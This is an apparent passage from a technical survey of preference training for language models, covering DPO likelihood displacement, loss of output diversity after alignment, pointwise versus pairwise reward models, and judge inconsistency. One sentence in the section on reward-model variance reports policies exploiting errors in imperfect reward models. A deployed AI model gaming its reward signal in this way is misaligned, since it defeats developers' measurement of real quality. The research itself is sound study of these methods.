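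Three changes prevented the drop. The most direct was adding a fine-tuning term that keeps the preferred responses likely. The second was training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but displacement returned with larger shares, so developers would have to discard most of their data. The third was using responses from a range of other models, labelled by people. The two responses in each of those pairs differed enough that the preferred one gained probability.

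DPO-Positive penalises any fall in a preferred response's probability below its reference value. The developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, tried several methods and chose this one for their released version, according to *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025). The method helps most when the two responses differ by only a few edits, according to the report, although the number of edits was a poor predictor of displacement in tests by Razin and colleagues.

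Protecting the preferred response doesn't solve every problem of this kind. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, and raising the probability of the first response always lowers that of the second. The data contain 50 comparisons of the first response with the third and only five of each other pair. DPO mainly fits the larger group and ends with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which makes the best response the least likely. The average reward is 0.90, less than the 1.00 that equal probabilities would give. DPO-Positive reverses the order in the same way. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best response a probability of 0.48. A large network is far less constrained than this policy, but its responses also share parameters, so the mix of pairs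 can affect its results too.

A fall in the preferred response's probability is sometimes desirable. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out that pairwise data alone can't show whether a fall is good or bad, because they don't measure how good the preferred response is. In the toy example, people prefer the vague answer C to the wrong answer D, yet the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ cuts C from 0.50 to 0.25 because the clear answers are better still. A penalty that kept C at 0.50 would make the policy worse. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, given how well DPO has worked there.

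### How far output narrows

Alignment also changes how widely a model spreads its probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure this with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens that a model chooses between at each step. For responses of $N$ tokens with total entropy $H$, it is

$$B = e^{H/N}.$$

A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Across several tasks, the branching factor of Llama base models was typically two to five times that of their aligned versions. The gap was widest at the start of a response, where it could be as large as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one. Even a factor of 1.2 leaves the equivalent of 80 million equally likely 100-token responses, so a low branching factor doesn't mean the model repeats itself word for word.

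These figures are for sampling at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.6, on science questions with worked examples in the prompt, the branching factor was 1.31 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 1.28 for its aligned version. Much of the difference in variety therefore depends on the task and the sampling settings.

Preference training causes only part of the narrowing. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. For the 13B version, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. In another public series of models, fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples preserved more variety than a single round.

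Yang, Li and Holtzman suspect that alignment mostly steers a model towards openings, such as "Sure", that lead to predictable text the base model could already produce. To test this, they generated responses with a base model, but took a word from a small aligned model whenever the base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of the aligned model's words came early in the response, and the branching factor dropped after them.

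In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared responses by meaning instead of by tokens. They drew 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks and measured the distances between the responses' embeddings. The table shows how many percentage points of the base model's diversity each training stage removed or restored.

| Series | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
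|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning for the Think series used reasoning from just two other models, which may be why the series lost so much variety before DPO began. Among 16 responses, the effective number of different ones fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final models. Vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so, so the aligned models were expressing the same content in different words. Switching off the Think models' reasoning didn't bring the variety back.

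Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct responses, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, and less than 10% on one set of programming problems. Stories became much more alike after training, but a judge model ranked them above the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Training doesn't have to narrow a model's outputs at every stage. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of a model's outputs with that of the texts it should resemble, and finds that some models are too varied. Supervised fine-tuning brought models closer to the target variety, whether they started with too much or too little. The paper accepts that preference optimisation reduces variety.

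### What narrowing does to later candidate pools

An aligned model's responses vary less, so a judge gains less by choosing among them. If alignment halves the standard deviation of the rewards, it also halves the gain of best-of-N over the average response. On school mathematics, a majority vote over 16 samples added 24 points to the accuracy of the Olmo 3 base model and 0.4 points to that of the final Think model. That comparison exaggerates the effect of reduced variety, because the Think model already solved 93% of the problems with one answer and had little room to improve. In a fairer comparison, between two versions with about 49% accuracy on a set of algebra problems, voting added 15 points for the version with twice the variety among its correct answers and 7 points for the other.

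A model that is less accurate with one sample can overtake a more accurate one as the number of samples grows. On a set of programming problems, Olmo 3 Instruct solved 81.2% with one sample, compared with 87.7% for Olmo 3 Think. With 16 samples, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

Raising the temperature is an unreliable way to get the variety back. On the science questions, raising it to 1 and removing the limit on unlikely tokens lowered the aligned Llama 3 70B model's accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 14.5 for the base model. This suggests that the aligned model had few alternatives to sample. The aligned 8B model, however, lost 12.5 points. Branching late in a response doesn't help much either. When Yang, Li and Holtzman restarted a reasoning model from partway through its own answers, accuracy fell sharply, so they recommend starting separate samples early in the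 response.

Narrow pools also produce the similar pairs that cause likelihood displacement. Llama 3 refused 74.4% of the unsafe requests. If every request had the same chance of being refused, two sampled responses to the same request would both be refusals about 55% of the time, but the actual share was above 70%. Much of the variation was therefore between requests, with the model refusing some consistently and answering others. DPO can't learn from that variation because it learns only from differences between responses to the same request.

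## Ranking compared with scoring responses one at a time

A judge that scored every response on one fixed scale could record that a model consistently refuses some unsafe requests and answers others, which DPO cannot do. But most systems that give scores learned to do so from comparisons, so scoring and ranking are not clearly separate.

### Three separate choices

Developers choose whether to show the judge one response or several, whether the training loss compares a score with a fixed target or with the scores of other responses, and whether the output is a number or a ranking.

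| System | Judge sees | Loss compares | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | one response | a score with a rating | a number |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | one response | two scores | a number |
| Pair model | two responses | a predicted choice with a recorded one | a preference |
| Language model prompted to rank | the whole list | nothing, if used untrained | an order |

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward model pointwise if it scores each response independently and pairwise if it takes two responses and returns the better one. These labels describe a model's input and output, but not how it was trained. Skywork-Reward, for example, scores one response at a time, though its developers trained it on 26 million preference pairs. The AceMath reward model also scores single responses, but it was trained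 on ranked lists.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, can turn pointwise scores into a comparison. The policy samples $G$ responses to a prompt and a judge gives them scores $s_1, \dots, s_G$. In the form that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, use, each response then gets an advantage of

$$\hat A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\text{sd}(s) + \epsilon},$$

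where $\bar s$ is the group's average score, $\text{sd}(s)$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the policy samples A, C, C and D from the toy example, the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 12, 11, 11 and 10 would give the same advantages.

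### What ranking loses and what it cancels

Suppose a judge scores three answers to one prompt 2, 1 and 0, and three answers to another prompt 12, 11 and 10. Both lists have the same order and the same gaps, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them the same win probabilities. If 5 is the lowest acceptable score, all the answers to the first prompt are bad and all the answers to the second are good, but comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't show this.

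A ranking always has a winner, even when every candidate is bad. Best-of-N returns that winner, and GRPO makes the policy more likely to produce it. A developer needs a threshold on an absolute scale to decide when to reject the whole pool, draw more samples or pass the question to a person. Comparing prompts, for example to find where a policy performs worst, also requires an absolute scale. A single ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another, although many judgements of the same pair can recover this under the Bradley-Terry model.

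A Bradley-Terry reward model's score doesn't solve this problem, because its zero point is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, which may keep score levels roughly comparable, but the loss doesn't require this. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) names the lack of a trustworthy threshold for acceptable responses as a key limitation of these models.

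Ranking also helps when the judge's standards vary between prompts. If a rater marks every answer about tax law two points too low, the error lowers all the candidates equally and doesn't affect their ranking.

It also suggests another reason why fitting implicit rewards to absolute labels worked badly in the LiPO experiment. An optimal policy's implicit reward is the true reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$, and this subtracted term varies by prompt. In the toy example at $\beta = 1$, implicit rewards of 2, 2, 1 and 0 would require probabilities that add up to 3.1, so no policy can meet those targets, although the optimal policy matches all the differences between them.

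### Regression on scores or on differences

A developer who already has numerical scores can still choose to train on the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when this helps. They assume $N_x$ prompts with $N_a$ responses each, or $N = N_x N_a$ in total, and a true reward of the form

$$r^*(x,y) = f^*(x,y) + b(x).$$

The model can represent $f^*$ but perhaps not the prompt-level shift $b(x)$. Value regression minimises the average of $(f(x,y_j) - r_j)^2$, where $r_j$ is the recorded score. Value difference regression takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and minimises the average of

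$$\big[\big(f(x,y_j) - f(x,y_k)\big) - (r_j - r_k)\big]^2.$$

For each prompt, this average is twice the variance of the model's errors, so a program can compute it without going through all the pairs.

A small invented dataset shows what can go wrong with value regression. Suppose the model can use only the length of an answer.

| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 9 |
| Easy | 2 | 10 |
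| Hard | 5 | 3 |
| Hard | 6 | 4 |

For both prompts, the longer answer is better by one point. Value regression fits a line through all four points with a slope of -1.35 points per unit of length, so it would pick the shorter answer every time. Difference regression gives the correct gain of one point per unit. A model that could recognise hard prompts would not make this mistake under either method.

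Lee and colleagues prove bounds on how far each method's predictions can be from the truth. They measure the average squared error after subtracting each prompt's average from both the predicted and the true rewards, since only differences within a prompt affect which response wins. If the model chooses among $M$ possible functions, the bounds hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ and are, up to constant factors,

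$$\text{value regression:} \quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta},$$

$$\text{difference regression:} \quad \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the best available function on the raw rewards, $F$ is the largest value any of the functions can give, $R$ is the largest possible reward, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the noise in the scores.

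The $\varepsilon$ in the bound for value regression does not shrink with more data. If a judge scored half the prompts three points too high and the other half three points too low, and no function could distinguish the two halves, $\varepsilon$ would be 9. The bound for difference regression does not have this term. It also divides $FR$ by the number of responses instead of the number of prompts, which makes that term eight times smaller when each prompt has eight responses. Both bounds keep the term $F^2/N_x$, because more responses to the same prompts give little information about new prompts.

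For linear models, which add up $d$ weighted features of the prompt and response, neither method is always better. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{value regression:} \quad \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon_1 d}{N_x} + \frac{\varepsilon_2 d}{N_x^2} + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2 \alpha_0^2 d}{N^2},$$

$$\text{difference regression:} \quad \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2 \alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}.$$

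The terms with $\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ come from shifts that the model can't represent, and they vanish if the model can represent every shift. The number of independent ways in which responses to the same prompt differ is $d_C$, which is at most $d$. The factor $\alpha_0$ is large when some informative features are rare, and $\alpha_C$ is large when informative differences are rare.

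One of their examples has a single prompt and a single feature, which equals 2 for a small share of responses and 1 for the rest. If that share is 1%, two sampled responses differ 2% of the time, so difference regression gets only noise from almost every pair. Value regression can learn the feature's weight from every response. In this case $\alpha_C^2$ is 13 times $\alpha_0^2$. Difference regression has the advantage when a rare feature belongs to the prompt and is the same for all its responses, because it can ignore the feature's weight, which value regression has to estimate.

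Simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt followed this pattern. Without a prompt-level shift, value regression chose better responses than ranking in all eight simulated problems. When responses of different quality rarely appeared together, it kept its advantage for small shifts but lost it as the shift grew.

Lee and colleagues compared difference regression with value regression on real responses from a small Llama model. They trained linear scorers on the model's internal representations of these responses, using scores from three public reward models. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, difference regression lost significantly less reward than value regression for all three reward models. With 512, the loss was 10% to 24% smaller. Preference datasets usually have between two and nine responses per prompt, so these gains may not carry over to them. The theory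 also assumes that the part of the reward the scorer can't represent depends only on the prompt, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether this holds for language models.

### Perfect order and slow training

A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still make reinforcement learning slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training also depends on how much the model's scores vary among responses the policy is likely to give. If $V$ is the variance of those scores, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. When the scores barely differ, the gradient is close to zero, and Razin and colleagues prove that it can't grow quickly.

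Two imaginary judges of the toy answers show the effect:

| Answer | Reference probability | True quality | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.10 each | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| C | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Judge P orders all five unequal pairs correctly. Judge Q puts the wrong answer D slightly above the vague answer C. The variance of the scores is 0.00005 for P and 0.62 for Q. If training can adjust each answer separately, the average true quality at first rises at a rate of

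$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 \, \big(q(y) - \bar q\big)\big(s(y) - \bar s\big),$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $s$ is the judge's score, and the bars denote averages over the policy's answers. This is 0.001 for P and 0.05 for Q, so the less accurate judge improves the policy about 50 times as fast at the start.

Best-of-N reverses the result because it uses only the order of the responses. With four samples, the selected response has an average true quality of 1.58 with judge P and 1.24 with judge Q, which picks D over C whenever the pool has no clear answer. Razin and colleagues prove that for best-of-N, no reward model can do better than one that orders responses perfectly.

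A developer could fix the problem by multiplying all of P's scores by 100. That doesn't work if a judge's scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others, because no single multiplier suits both. GRPO rescales each group separately, so P's scores would give the same advantages as the true scores. But GRPO also magnifies meaningless differences. Scores of 7.01, 7.00, 7.00 and 6.99 give advantages as large as scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

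To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true measure of quality. They trained several less accurate reward models on its preferences and made a version of ArmoRM that ranked responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale and used each reward model to train Pythia 2.8B. The table shows four of the seven reward models.

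| Judge | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with smaller gaps raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models did better than ArmoRM. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could shrink as the policy began to exploit their errors.

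High variance in a reward model's scores can't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one whose scores varied most produced the largest gains in its own score, but not in true quality. The most effective reward model also differed from one policy to another, because a reward model may be better at distinguishing between one policy's usual responses than another's.

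### Position, cycles and repeated judgements

A judge that compares several responses can be influenced by their order. Zhang and colleagues point out that models that read two responses in sequence can change their verdict when the responses swap places, and that shuffling the training data reduces the problem without removing it. A judge that scores one response at a time can't have this bias. Judging every pair in both orders exposes the bias but doubles the number of comparisons.

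Pairwise judgements can also contradict one another. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues had language models compare every pair among four responses and counted how often the results contained a cycle. The rate was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would produce a cycle 62.5% of the time.

A judge can produce fewer cycles and still be less accurate. With one prompt, the judge Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 85.7% and produced cycles in 6.7% of cases. With a more cautious prompt, its accuracy fell to 76.8% and its cycle rate to 2.3%. Liu and colleagues explain that a judge that often declares ties makes fewer choices that could contradict one another.

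One method treats cycles as random errors and removes them before training. It finds an order of the responses that agrees with most of the judgements, discards the judgements that conflict with it, and scores each response by its wins minus its losses in the judgements that remain. In a three-way cycle, each judgement is equally suspect, so the choice of which to discard is arbitrary.

Zhang and colleagues instead treat cycles as something a preference model should be able to represent. Their model turns each response into a vector instead of a number. In the simplest version, with two coordinates, the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

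$$v_{i1} v_{j2} - v_{i2} v_{j1}.$$

Swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the score, so their order doesn't affect the result. Three responses whose vectors have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time. The model processes each response once, as a Bradley-Terry model does, and then compares the vectors with very little extra computation.

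On four datasets built to contain cycles, this model predicted every held-out preference correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. Bradley-Terry models rank responses in a fixed order, which can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so they could score no more than about 67%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the vector model led by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter base model but by only 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. Policies trained with the vector model usually won more often on AlpacaEval 2, partly because they wrote longer answers. After three rounds of the paper's own training method with the 8-billion-parameter vector model, the raw win rate was 41.5%, compared with 38.6% with a Bradley-Terry model. After adjusting for length, the Bradley-Terry model led by 40.4% to 39.0%.

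A cycle is probably a mistake if it comes from a single judge applying one standard, but in a group with mixed tastes, as in the Paris example, removing the cycle would hide a real disagreement.

Ranking a whole list at once prevents cycles within that list, but repeated rankings can still disagree. Devine (*Are You Sure?*, 2024) had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling the responses each time. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked responses came top in all five rankings, and 20.2% of the bottom-ranked ones came bottom every time. Because the responses were shuffled, these figures reflect both position bias and random variation.

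Devine then trained a model on the best and worst responses from each list. In five of six languages, training on only the half of the prompts with the most consistent rankings worked as well as or better than training on all of them. He suggests that rankings are inconsistent when responses are hard to tell apart, as "Paris" and "The capital city of France is Paris" would be. If so, ranking the same responses repeatedly is a way to find near-ties that a single ranking doesn't show. The judge was GPT-4, which is now an old model, and newer ones may rank more consistently.

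### The cost of judging

Scoring $N$ responses takes $N$ calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$. The table also estimates how much text the judge reads, assuming 84 words per prompt and 136 per response, the averages in the annotation data described earlier.

| Responses | Calls, one at a time | Calls, all pairs | Words, one at a time | Words, all pairs | Words, one list |
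|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 880 | 2,136 | 628 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 1,760 | 9,968 | 1,172 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 3,520 | 42,720 | 2,260 |

Ranking a list in one call requires the least reading, and even ranking a list of eight five times takes about 60% as much reading as comparing all the pairs. A knockout tournament also takes far fewer calls than comparing all pairs, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response in the group, and a tournament gives only crude rewards because it eliminates half the responses after one comparison. A judge that writes out its reasoning must generate that text on every call, which further increases the computation needed to compare all pairs.

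### Head-to-head results

Liu and colleagues trained policies with different kinds of reward, all based on the same judge, Qwen3-32B. For the pointwise reward, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10. For the listwise reward, it ranked the whole group of responses. The pairwise reward was the share of comparisons a response won. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a related algorithm, and ran each method five times. Arena-Hard scores are percentages, and the other two benchmarks use ten-point scales.

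| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | MT-Bench, 14B | WritingBench, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench, 8B | WritingBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1 | 7.31 | 7.95 | 49.2 | 6.58 | 7.65 |
| Pointwise | 48.4 | 7.93 | 8.12 | 50.2 | 7.32 | 7.86 |
| Listwise | 49.4 | 7.33 | 8.24 | 50.8 | 7.38 | 8.11 |
| Pairwise | 51.6 | 7.58 | 8.44 | 51.9 | 6.89 | 8.39 |
| Pairwise, cycles removed | 52.9 | 8.06 | 8.56 | 52.5 | 7.46 | 8.37 |

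The MT-Bench columns show the first turn of each conversation. The plain pairwise reward scored higher than the pointwise one on Arena-Hard and WritingBench with both policies, but lower on these first turns. Removing cycles added 1.3 and 0.6 points on Arena-Hard, where repeated runs of the same method typically varied by about one point. The pairwise judge made many more judgements than the pointwise one, so averaging several pointwise ratings of each response might have narrowed the gap.

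The judge's size and the question it is asked can matter more than whether it rates or ranks responses. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models with up to 8 billion parameters on choosing the best of four responses from RewardBench 2. On average, the models chose the best response 17.3% of the time with pointwise ratings, 21.0% with listwise rankings, and 19.7% with pairwise comparisons. Random guessing would score 25%, so either the worse responses misled these judges or the judges often gave ties or unusable answers.

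No format was best for every model. Qwen3 8B scored 32.2% with pointwise ratings and 15.3% with listwise rankings, while Mistral 7B scored 7.9% and 30.6%. Wang and colleagues got better results with a method that scores each response without comparing it to others. The model predicts which instruction the response was written for, and the response is scored by how many words the prediction shares with the real instruction. This method averaged 34.5%.

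Larger trained reward models perform about equally well whether they score responses one at a time or compare them in pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reproduces results for three 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek. Averaged over three benchmarks, a Bradley-Terry model scored 64.3%, a pair model 62.9%, and a model that writes a critique before scoring a response 64.5%. The average leaves out RewardBench, where the pair model did best, because some models may have been trained on its test data.

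Laboratories use both ranking and one-at-a-time scoring. Liu and colleagues describe pairwise comparison by a language model as a core component in aligning Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. But in the survey of reward models for reasoning, most of the text-only models that judge complete responses, including DeepSeek's critique-writing model, score each response separately.

### Scores that keep an absolute scale

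Some newer reward models learn from comparisons but also tie their scores to a fixed scale. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the rating distributions of the preferred and the rejected response, the probability that the preferred one gets the higher rating is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sum_{s} p_w(s) \sum_{t < s} p_l(t).$$

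Suppose the model gives the preferred response probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and gives the rejected response 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The preferred response then gets the higher rating 63% of the time, the two tie 26% of the time, and the rejected response gets the higher rating 11% of the time. Training maximises the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating. The spread of each distribution also indicates the model's uncertainty about the rating.

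Training on pairs alone would still not establish what a given rating means. It would also push preferred responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom, even when both are good. The method therefore adds labels of good, normal or bad for some of the responses and trains the model to keep each labelled response's ratings within the part of the scale that matches its label. Two good responses can then differ in rating without either being rated as bad.

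The labels barely changed how well the model ranked responses. On the same three benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 68.5% without the labels and 68.9% with them. Those benchmarks test only the order of responses, so they don't measure whether a rating of "good" means the same thing for every prompt.

Bai, Tang and colleagues (*Think Before You Score*, 2026) saw the same drift towards the extremes in a reward model for generated images. They first trained it on about 48,000 examples with expert-checked scores, then used some 4,000 preference pairs to make it better at telling images apart. With a reward based on the Bradley-Terry model, the scores of preferred images kept rising and those of rejected images kept falling, because a wider gap always increased the reward. For instance, raising the gap from 1 point to 8 increases the Bradley-Terry probability from 0.73 to more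 than 0.999.

Their alternative stops rewarding a wider gap between the scores once the gap exceeds a margin $m$. The model scores each image in a pair several times without seeing the other image. A score for the preferred image earns a reward of 1 if it is more than $m$ above the rejected image's average score, and 0 otherwise. A score for the rejected image earns 1 if it is more than $m$ below the preferred image's average, and 0 otherwise. If $m$ is 0.5, average scores of 8 and 7 are already far enough apart, so the reward doesn't push them towards 10 and 0. The model learns from the pairs to separate two good images, while the level of its scores still comes from the examples that experts scored.
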